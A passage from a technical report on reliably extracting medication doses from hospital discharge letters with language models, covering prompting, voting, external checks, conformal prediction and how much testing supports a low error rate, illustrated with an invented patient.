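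This is a single incident, and a commercial product involves more than a prompt, so the case can't show how often zero-shot prompting fails. It does show how an error can spread once it is in the record. Whoever sent the invitation had no reason to doubt the diagnosis, and the error came to light only because the patient knew he wasn't diabetic.

Similar reports have followed about AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes cases collected by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another with a similar name. Another summary left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reports that a patient found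 a false claim of drug use in a medical letter. Patients noticed many of these errors, so the known cases probably underrepresent mistakes that a patient wouldn't recognise.

A controlled test can also find those mistakes, because the researchers know what was said. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test in which Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one mock consultation, a clinician suggested a splint for the patient's thumb, then decided on a wrist brace instead. One scribe's note recorded that the thumb splint had been applied. A model that gives Mrs K.'s digoxin dose as 250 micrograms would make the same mistake, because the old dose is in the letter and only the rest of the sentence shows that the hospital had changed it.

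## Which techniques make the outputs more reliable, and by how much?

Suppose a model enters Mrs K.'s old digoxin dose in one run out of twenty. Running the prompt three times and taking the most common answer would nearly always correct this mistake, but not one that the model makes in every run. Other techniques also remove only some errors, so the practice needs to know which errors each one removes.

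### Adding examples

The simplest change is to stop prompting zero-shot and add demonstrations. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, compared the options on GPT-4o-mini with 200 questions from each of six benchmarks:

| Prompt | Average accuracy | Elementary mathematics | Yes-or-no reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
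| Zero-shot | 74.5% | 54.5% | 90.0% |
| 200 fixed examples | 77.8% | 60.5% | 88.5% |
| The five most similar examples from a pool of 300 | 78.3% | 66.0% | 87.5% |
| No examples, instructions rewritten automatically | 74.0% | 53.0% | 89.5% |

Examples helped most in mathematics and slightly lowered scores on reading questions. Krazius and colleagues tested only whether the best method on each benchmark beat the runner-up and found no significant differences. The results therefore give little reason to prefer retrieved examples to fixed ones.

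Examples can also reduce accuracy. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues found that Mathstral-7B, a small mathematics model from 2024, solved 83.8% of GSM8K's school problems without examples, but never more than 74.2% with up to 16 human-written solutions in the prompt. The unfamiliar style of the solutions seems to have caused the drop, because accuracy returned to 83.6% when the examples were solutions that Mathstral had generated. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, improved from 67.3% to 80.3% with human-written examples, but it did slightly better when the prompt contained the sentence "Let's think step by step" instead of examples.

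In the same experiment, examples alone were a slow way to get the format right. A scoring program looked for a marker before the final number, and Qwen2.5-7B's answers passed 3% of the time with one example and 81% with 16. With one example and an instruction stating the format, 83% passed. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) also concludes that examples mainly help strong models match the output format and rarely improve their reasoning.

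The effect of adding examples varies widely outside mathematics too. In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), 16 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of questions from 52.2% to 73.5%, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B got notably worse. In *Absurd World* (2026), adding examples to reasoning puzzles lowered the score of a version of DeepSeek-R1 from perfect to between 88% and 98%. All these models are now old, so the practice would have to test examples on its own model.

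The evidence closest to the practice's task favours detailed instructions. The *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (2025) reports that commercial models with zero-shot prompts dominated the top ranks in a contest to extract doctors' orders from consultations. Examples made a much larger difference in Alloy, where GPT-5 had trouble with the language itself. The practice uses JSON, a familiar format that constrained decoding can enforce, so its examples should instead show conventions, such as how to record a dose that changes after a week.

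### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can help when prompting reaches its limit. Bobkova, Zanella-Calzada and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Posology Structuration*, converted 129 French dosage instructions into structured fields and counted a result as correct only if every field was right:

| Method | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, simple prompt | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, refined prompt with examples and common mistakes | 73% |
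| Gemini 1.5 Flash, fine-tuned | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, fine-tuned and with part of the refined prompt | 84% |
| Older system combining a small trained model with hand-written rules | 85% |
| Older system, with the language model for uncertain cases | 91% |

The fine-tuning data came from about 1,200 of the older system's outputs, so the language model was partly learning to imitate the system it was compared with. This may explain why it didn't outperform that system. With only 129 instructions, each figure also has a margin of error of at least five points.

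The combination did best because the two systems made different mistakes. The older system missed phrases such as "si besoin" ("if needed"). Gemini handled these better, but misread an instruction to take two capsules in the morning and evening as two capsules once a day, which halves the daily dose.

The refined prompt didn't transfer well to another model. Gemini 1.5 Pro was more accurate than Flash with the simple prompt, but 8% less accurate with the prompt refined for Flash. A practice that changes models may have to refine its prompt again.

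### Reasoning mode

Reasoning mode helps most when a task involves several steps. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated its effect by running two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using the same weights. Each model answered every question in five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge eight times. With reasoning on, the share of questions answered correctly in fewer than half the attempts fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

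However, the errors that remained with reasoning were more repetitive. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would be identical. It rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, including from 30% to 49% for the larger model on MATH-500. A second run is therefore less likely to expose an error when reasoning is used.

The gains are smaller on simpler tasks. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested how well models sort short texts by topic, sentiment or irony. Asking large models such as GPT-5.2 to reason step by step typically improved results by only 1% to 3%. More elaborate methods could make results much worse. When GPT-4o-mini explored a tree of alternative lines of reasoning, its score on news topics fell from 83 to 48 out of 100.

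Copying a single dose from a letter is more like sorting texts than solving equations, so reasoning will probably bring a modest benefit on most letters. It is more likely to matter when a letter covers stopping a drug, restarting it and changing the dose.

### Voting over repeated runs

In majority voting, also called self-consistency, the software runs a prompt several times and keeps the most common answer. If each run is right with probability p and errors are independent, the majority of three runs is right with probability

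p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.95, this is 99.3%, and five votes give 99.9%. But these figures assume that every question is equally likely to go wrong. The table compares that case with one in which the model always gets 2% of questions wrong:

| How the errors fall | One run | Three votes | Five votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question fails 5% of the time | 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 100% |
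| 2% always fail, the rest fail 3.1% of the time | 95% | 97.7% | 98.0% | 98% |

Real errors are much less independent than assumed in the first row. In Althoubi's tests on MATH-500, going from one run to eight removed only about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the other four benchmarks, it removed 16% of errors for reasoning models and 9% for non-reasoning models.

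Voting lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is the most likely one. In the invented example of Mrs K.'s furosemide, the model answered 80 mg slightly more often than 40 mg. If the practice wants the long-term dose of 40 mg, a single run is right about 45% of the time, a vote of three 43%, and a vote of 101 only about 18%.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of hard science questions for one small model and 65.7% for another. Overall accuracy can still rise if the gains on other questions are larger. For example, a rise from 60% to 100% on one question outweighs a drop from 10% to zero on another.

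Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, investigated why repeated runs of a model so often agree on the same wrong answer. They simulated independent runs in which each question had its own most likely wrong answers, estimated from other runs. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement. The runs behaved like throws of the same loaded die, so adding runs only made the favoured answer more certain. For GPT-4.1, the simulation accounted for 81% to 93% of the agreement on multiple-choice science questions, but only 59% to 78% on competition mathematics.

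Combining answers from different models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also weighted weak and strong models equally, so a panel of equally strong models might do better.

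Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. None significantly beat an unweighted vote after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Rewording the prompt for each vote could help when small differences in wording can change a close decision, but it can't supply a missing rule.

### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better on a long task if the software applies it to each small step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and any wrong move counted as failure.

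Their system, MAKER, uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The software keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a correct answer with probability p competes with one wrong answer, the chance that the correct one wins is

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

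In other words, a lead of k votes raises the odds of the correct answer to the power k. For a task of s steps, the chance of making no mistakes is this probability raised to the power s. With an error rate of one in 1,000 per step, about the level of the model they used, the 20-disk puzzle works out as follows:

| Required lead, k | Chance that a step is wrong | Chance of finishing without an error |
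|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | practically 0 |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, and made every move correctly. The software also discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because errors were far more common in long responses. Discarding these responses reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

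Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program can solve the same puzzle, but their result is useful because it shows when voting can make a long task reliable. Someone must be able to divide the task into small steps, the answers must be easy to compare, and the correct answer must be more likely than any wrong one at every step. Converting thousands of table entries by a fixed rule might qualify, but writing a treatment plan wouldn't, because its steps aren't known in advance and two good answers rarely match.

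Splitting up Mrs K.'s record is less promising. The model could list her medicines in one call and extract each dose in a separate call, but each of those later calls would still need the whole letter to tell old doses from new ones. With k = 3, voting would make the digoxin dose very reliable, raising its odds from 15.5:1 to about 3,700:1. For furosemide, voting would raise the odds in favour of 80 mg from 1.2:1 to 1.7:1, regardless of which dose the practice wanted.

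Lowering the temperature changes the odds in the same way as voting. When a choice depends on a single token, a lead of five votes at temperature 1 has the same effect as one run at temperature 0.2. Voting is worth the extra runs mainly when the model can reach an answer by different lines of reasoning.

### Checks outside the model

A calculator, database or rule-based program can catch errors that the model makes repeatedly, because it doesn't tend to make the same ones. If a letter gives a patient's weight and a dose in milligrams per kilogram, the model can extract both numbers and a calculator can multiply them. A program can also compare a dose with the maximum for that drug.

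Unit checks are especially useful. In *Customizing Open-Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction across Heterogeneous EHR Systems*, Fei, Turali and colleagues (2025) extracted prescriptions for opioid addiction from several clinics' records. Their best model matched the correct values 93.0% of the time. Some errors came from reading a weight, such as "250 g", as the number of doses per day, and the researchers recommend a unit check to prevent this.

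They also suggest filling in missing doses with the drug's typical values. That may be reasonable for research on large groups of patients, but it would be dangerous for Mrs K. A typical digoxin dose could be the one that made her ill, and the record wouldn't show that the dose was a guess.

A program can extract information from simple, regular text without a language model. *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures in heart failure* compared GPT-4o with a program that searches for fixed patterns. Both did well, and Bobkova and colleagues describe GPT-4o's advantage as slight. GPT-4o sometimes output a dose where it shouldn't have.

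A second language model can judge meaning, which simple programs can't, but it is a less independent check. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time. Narrower questions may help. To check doses extracted from drug labels, *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* asked a strong model four separate questions about each one:

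1. Is this a dose of the right drug, and not a rate or an adjustment?
2. Is it the complete dose?
3. What type of dose is it, such as a maximum or a maintenance dose?
4. Which patients is it for?

The software accepted the dose only if all four answers agreed with the extracted record. The practice could add a fifth question about whether the dose still applies after discharge. The model might get this question wrong too, but it would at least have to answer it directly.

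### Leaving uncertain cases to a person

Selective prediction means letting a system answer only when its confidence is above a threshold and passing the other cases to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, but it lowers selective risk only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than correct ones.

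The most obvious measure of confidence is agreement between runs, but it is imperfect. Researchers often rate confidence measures by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. Zhang and colleagues found that agreement scored between 0.61 and 0.85.

To see what this range means, suppose 5% of the practice's records are wrong and staff check the fifth with the lowest confidence. The figures below assume that the confidence scores of right and wrong records follow bell curves of equal width:

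| AUROC | Wrong records that staff would check | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 5.0% |
| 0.61 | 32% | 4.2% |
| 0.85 | 70% | 1.9% |

Even at 0.85, nearly a third of the wrong records would go straight into the database. A confidence measure may also stop working when the settings change. Althoubi found that a high probability for the tokens in Qwen3-8B's answer was a sign of a correct answer with reasoning off, but of an error with reasoning on.

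Conformal prediction uses past cases to choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Instead of always giving one answer, it returns a set of answers that will contain the correct one at a chosen rate. For doses, it works like this:

1. The practice collects n letters with checked records, called calibration cases, and chooses a tolerated miss rate, α.
2. For each letter, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct dose. The share of repeated runs that returned the dose can serve as this probability.
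3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q.
4. For each new letter, it keeps every dose whose score is no higher than q.

With 499 letters and a tolerated miss rate of 1%, q is the 495th score. If the new letter is like the calibration letters, the score of its correct dose is equally likely to fall at any of the 500 positions among them. It therefore has at least a 495 in 500 chance of being no higher than q:

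Pr(the set contains the correct dose) ≥ 1 − α = 99%

Suppose q is 0.90. For Mrs K.'s digoxin, 125 scores 0.07 and 250 scores 0.94, so only 125 stays in the set and the software can enter it. For furosemide, 80 scores 0.46 and 40 scores 0.55, so both stay and the letter goes to a person.

The guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, but a poor model produces large sets. If the model never returns the correct dose for 2% of letters, those letters all score 1. With a tolerated miss rate of 1%, q will then usually be 1 too, so the set includes every possible dose and every letter goes to a person. The method can't remove the errors that voting fails to correct, but it stops the practice from promising 99% when the model can't achieve it.

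The guarantee is also an average over all letters. If letters with a staged dose change are rare, the system could miss the correct dose in half of them and still meet the 99% target. The guarantee does not apply separately to the records that the software enters automatically. If 80% of the sets contain a single dose and all the misses fall among them, the error rate for those records is 1.25%.

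Most importantly, the guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that the order in which cases arrive does not affect their probabilities. A new hospital, letter template or model version could break the assumption, and the calculation would not reveal it. The practice would then have to collect new calibration letters.

### What would still go wrong with the medication record?

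In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) turned 300,720 American discharge summaries into structured tables, a task very close to the practice's. They extracted discharge medicines with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, constraining its output to a schema and automatically retrying any output that failed a check. Three doctors then compared a sample of 171 records with the original summaries.

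The records were right for 97.2% of medicines, but only 84.8% of letters had no errors at all. The doctors' reviews found 45 errors:

| Error in discharge medicines | Count |
|---|---|
| Medicine missing | 21 |
| Wrong detail, such as the frequency | 13 |
| Entry not supported by the letter | 7 |
| Meaning changed | 4 |

In one letter, the hospital prescribed a single 40 mg dose of furosemide, but the record listed it as a daily medicine with no end date. The output followed the schema, so the automatic checks did not reject it.

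The accuracy figures exclude the 24.2% of judgments that the doctors marked as ambiguous. Many of these concerned letters that didn't give a medicine's strength. One doctor routinely marked such cases as ambiguous, while others approved them. The practice would have to decide how to handle these cases.

Extracting the discharge medicines cost €581, or about 0.2 cents per letter. The practice could therefore afford a much stronger model and several runs per letter. Its main cost would be staff time, so it should use the techniques that direct staff to the right records:

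1. The prompt states a rule for doses that change and includes a few checked, anonymised letters that show it.
2. The model reasons before it fills in the record, and the schema has a field for how long each dose lasts.
3. A program checks that each dose and unit appears in the letter and is below the drug's maximum. It also flags any medicine with two doses in the letter, and any drug name that is in the letter but not in the record.
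4. A second run uses a different wording, and staff check any record that changes.
5. A person always compares the record with the letter for digoxin and other drugs with a narrow safety margin.

No study has tested this exact combination. The table shows which errors it should catch and how they could still get through:

| Error | Most likely to catch it | How it could get through |
|---|---|---|
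| Digoxin 125 mg | Unit and maximum-dose checks | The letter contains the same error and the drug has no maximum on file |
| Digoxin 250 micrograms | Flag for two doses, then a person | The person trusts the record without reading the letter |
| Furosemide 80 mg with no end date | Rule in the prompt, flag for two doses | The person misses the words "for one week" |
| Medicine missing | Comparison of drug names | The letter misspells the name or uses an unfamiliar brand |
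| Wrong dose in the hospital's letter | A doctor or pharmacist who knows the patient | The dose looks normal |

Flagging any letter that gives two doses for the same medicine needs no judgment from the model, but it may send too many letters to staff. Many discharge letters list a patient's medicines both on admission and at discharge, so every changed dose would trigger the flag. The practice would have to test the flag on old letters to see whether staff could manage the workload.

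The checks can also reject a correct record and accept a wrong one. Suppose the hospital had written that Mrs K. was taking digoxin 250 micrograms on admission and had "restarted at half the previous dose". The correct entry, 125 micrograms, would fail the check because that number isn't in the letter. The old dose would pass, and it wouldn't be flagged because the letter contains only one dose. A person would still compare the record with the letter for digoxin, but for a drug outside the narrow-margin group, the old dose would go into the database if both runs returned it.

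## How much testing would show that the error rate is low enough?

The checks described above would still let some wrong doses into the database. The practice has to decide how many it can accept, then show by testing that the real number is lower. Engineers who build shutdown systems and railway signals have for decades used methods that give the minimum number of tests for each target error rate.

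### Targets from industrial safety

IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). A level applies to a safety function, which is one specified action that prevents an accident or limits its effects. An example is opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar (IEC, 2022).

The table gives the failure rates for each level. The last column shows how many uses without a failure would support the strict end of the range in the second column. It comes from an annex to the standard, reprinted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022).

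| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use | Failure-free uses, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300,000 |

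The IEC lists emergency shutdown systems, railway signalling, crane load indicators and medical devices as typical uses. It also lists decision-support tools whose errors affect safety, which might cover a medication record. But the second column is meant for functions that are needed at most once a year. A shutdown system that fails one time in 10,000 and is needed once a year will fail about once in 10,000 years. If the practice receives 5,000 letters a year, the same rate produces a wrong record about once every two years.

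The practice should therefore set its own target. If it can accept one dangerous wrong dose in ten years, the rate has to be below 1 in 50,000 letters. In the study of American discharge summaries, about 15% had at least one error in the medicines. Many of those errors were probably harmless, but 15% is 7,500 times the target rate.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose every letter has the same chance p of a dangerous error, and errors are independent. The chance that n test letters all come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

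(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model makes no errors in n independent tests, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n. The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996. About 3,000 error-free tests therefore support a rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 support a rate below 1 in 10,000. The practice's target of 1 in 50,000 would take about 150,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 is replaced by 4.6.

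The 95% describes how reliably the test screens out bad models, not how likely a model that passes is to meet the target. A model with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse has at most a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 letters without an error. However, good models often fail the test as well. A model with a true rate of 1 in 3,000, three times better than the target, has only a 37% chance of passing. To have a 95% chance, it would need a rate of about 1 in 58,000.

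A single failure raises the bound by more than half, from 3/n to 4.7/n:

| Failures seen | Upper bound on the error rate | Tests needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17,000 |

With one failure in 3,000 letters, the practice can claim only that the error rate is below about 1 in 630. Testing another 1,700 letters in the hope that they contain no failures would give a model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 a second way to pass, raising its chance of passing from 5% to 7.7%. The practice should therefore fix the number of letters and permitted failures before it starts testing.

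Daniels and Tudor say that a tester who sees a failure has to start again. This is true if the test uses the annex's figures, which allow no failures, or if someone fixes the fault. If the practice rewrites its prompt after the failure, it has a new system with no test record.

### Why ten runs of one letter aren't ten tests

The bound assumes that tests are independent, but repeated runs of the same letter are not. If the model always misreads one hospital's abbreviation, ten runs of a letter containing it reveal no more than one run.

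Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. For m runs of each case and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same case, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If a test runs each of 1,000 letters ten times, and the correlation between runs of the same letter is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 10,000 runs then provide about as much information as 10,000 / 5.5 = 1,800 independent tests. If none of the runs contains an error, they support an error rate of at most about 1 in 600, rather than the 1 in 3,300 that the simple formula gives.

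A correlation of 0.5 could arise if the model handled most letters perfectly but got a few difficult ones wrong half the time. Ten runs would almost certainly expose any difficult letter in the test. If no errors appeared, fewer than 3 letters in 1,000 would be difficult, and the error rate would be below half that, or 1 in 667. The design effect gives a similar figure, but it was developed for averages and is only approximate for rare failures.

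A test without failures provides no information about the correlation, so the practice would have to guess it or use an estimate from a test in which the model did fail. The safest assumption is a correlation of 1, which means counting each letter once, however many times it is run.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats each run as an independent trial and uses the observed failures to predict how many will occur in sustained use. This method is reasonable for one prompt sent many times, but the result doesn't apply to prompts outside the test.

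Repeated runs still help identify unstable cases. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), the results of a single run over 80 prompts favored one model's answer on 41. Repeated runs showed a dependable preference for that model, with a probability above 0.75, on only 23.

Failures in real use cluster as well. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) analysed how often self-driving cars on Californian roads dropped out of autonomous mode. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. Once the analysis allowed for this extra variation, an apparent improvement over time was no longer distinguishable from chance.

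### Rates too low to test

In 1993, two papers argued that testing alone can't establish the failure rates that aircraft and similar systems require. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

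Fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the testing enough. A program's common faults appear early and the rare ones remain, so each further fault takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from six real programs and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the chance of a further period t without failure, after a period t₀ without one, is

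t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after 3,000 clean letters the practice would have only an even chance that the next 3,000 are all clean. A claim about a billion hours of operation needs about a billion hours of evidence, unless the observer already had good reason to believe it.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set a fixed limit, such as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, although their work is often cited for one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measuring software reliability is practical only in some cases.

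Testing is more feasible for the practice than for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing against their one-in-a-billion target would take 1.1 million years for software that handles ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for software that handles one a day. A language model can process many letters at once, and at the price in the discharge-summary study, 30,000 letters would cost about €60.

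Someone must still know the right answer for each letter. At five minutes a letter, a pharmacist would need 2,500 hours to prepare 30,000 correct records. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about conventional software, arguing that faster computers have made very large tests feasible, so doubts about whether a test can detect wrong answers now matter more. If one reference record in 1,000 is wrong, even a perfect model will appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 letters, and a person has to resolve each discrepancy.

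### Evidence from before the test

Prior evidence can reduce the number of tests needed, but only if it is strong. One possible source is the track record of the development method. If a method has produced n products that all met their targets, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product will meet its targets at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product will fall short.

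An expert often has only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed a way to reason cautiously from such beliefs by assuming the worst about everything they leave open. Before any testing, this means treating the remaining 10% as the probability that the model fails on every letter, so the cautious estimate is that it has about a 1 in 10 chance of failing on the next one.

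Testing helps a great deal here, because a model that always failed would fail the first test. After 3,000 letters without a failure, the worst case still consistent with the belief gives a failure chance of about 1 in 8,800, compared with about 1 in 3,000 without the belief. This gain depends entirely on whether the 90% is justified, and the practice has no good grounds for it because published error rates for discharge letters are so high.

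*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to language models. Its method uses a set of plausible priors and reports the range of conclusions they lead to. It also calculates the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, which is easier to interpret than an error rate. The practice would have less than a 1% chance of a year without a wrong record at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, and a 90% chance at 1 in 50,000. The method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, which suits single letters but not an agent that remembers earlier work.

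### Making the target easier

The practice can collect evidence while it uses the system if staff check every record at first. This tests the system on real letters, and the checking replaces work that staff would have done anyway. At 20 letters per working day, checking 3,000 would take about seven months. Checking the 150,000 needed for the strict target would take 30 years, and the provider would have replaced the model many times by then.

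Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could start with a less strict requirement, as long as everyone treats this as a decision about acceptable risk. The practice, for example, could drop the routine check for low-risk medicines after 3,000 letters without an error, but keep it for digoxin.

It is better to design the whole system so that no single part has to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety has to come from separate mechanisms.

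Suppose a pharmacist checks every record and misses at most one dangerous error in 20. The model can then meet the overall target of 1 in 50,000 with an error rate of 1 in 2,500, which 7,500 clean letters would support. The practice can test the pharmacist with planted errors, and catching all 59 out of 59 would support a miss rate below 5%. Together, the two tests require about a twentieth as many cases as the 150,000 letters needed to test the model on its own, but they give only 90% confidence that both claims hold.

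This calculation multiplies the two rates, so it assumes that the pharmacist is no worse at catching the model's real errors than at catching the planted ones. A confusing letter may well mislead both the model and the pharmacist. Butler and Finelli criticise the same assumption in systems where separately written programs vote. In one experiment they describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

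A test of feasible length may not reveal joint failures. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and the versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. If the engineers then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would calculate a failure rate over 300 times too low. Pan and colleagues report similar joint failures among AI agents that use the same model. Planted errors should therefore imitate mistakes the model has made, such as an old dose that looks normal.

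### Testing where failures are likely

Most randomly chosen letters are easy and reveal little about rare failures. A tester can learn more from the same number of letters by choosing difficult ones more often and correcting for this afterwards, which is called importance sampling. If staged doses appear in 5% of real letters but in half of the test letters, each failure on a letter with a staged dose counts as 0.05/0.5, or a tenth, of a failure.

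*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this method to estimate very low failure rates in language models. Its target is 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Showing this with ordinary sampling would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. The researchers turned school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates whose details could vary. An algorithm learned which versions were most likely to cause failures and drew more of those. For three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. Models with almost the same accuracy on standard benchmarks had quite different failure rates.

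This is the most direct evidence that testers can measure very low failure rates in language models, but the task is unusually convenient because a program can generate unlimited versions of a mathematics problem and calculate each answer. Nobody can generate realistic discharge letters as easily, or say exactly how common each kind is. The method also depends on finding the failures, so if the test never includes a kind of letter that causes errors, no correction will account for those errors.

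### When the prompt, the model or the letters change

A test result applies only to the system that the practice tested. For conventional software, Daniels and Tudor say that the version, hardware and pattern of use must stay the same. Pan and colleagues extend this to AI systems, where a change to the prompt, the model or a connected tool can invalidate earlier evidence. They recommend recording each change and retesting the parts it affects. Those parts are hard to identify with a zero-shot prompt, because a new sentence about furosemide could also change the entry for digoxin.

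Retesting doesn't have to take as much work as the first test. The practice still has the letters and their correct records, so it can run the new version on all the letters and use a program to find where the output differs from the records. However, if someone edits the prompt to fix failures on those letters, a second run with no errors shows mainly that the fixes worked. The practice would need to test new letters to support a claim about future ones.

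The letters can also change while the system stays the same. Suppose the model makes a dangerous error in 1 of 10,000 letters with unchanged doses and 1 of 200 letters with changed ones. If a fifth of the letters contain a changed dose, the overall rate is

0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.00108

or about 1 in 930. If the hospital opens a heart clinic and the share rises to half, the rate becomes 1 in 390, although the model is no worse at either kind of letter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call the expected mix of inputs the operational profile and include it in their calculation. The practice can do the same if it records results separately for each kind of letter.

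Reweighting can't help with a kind of input the test didn't include. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. They conclude that such statistics often create false confidence. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. Both arguments give the practice a reason to keep checking a random sample of records after the test.

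## What do safety standards, regulators and model providers ask for before use?

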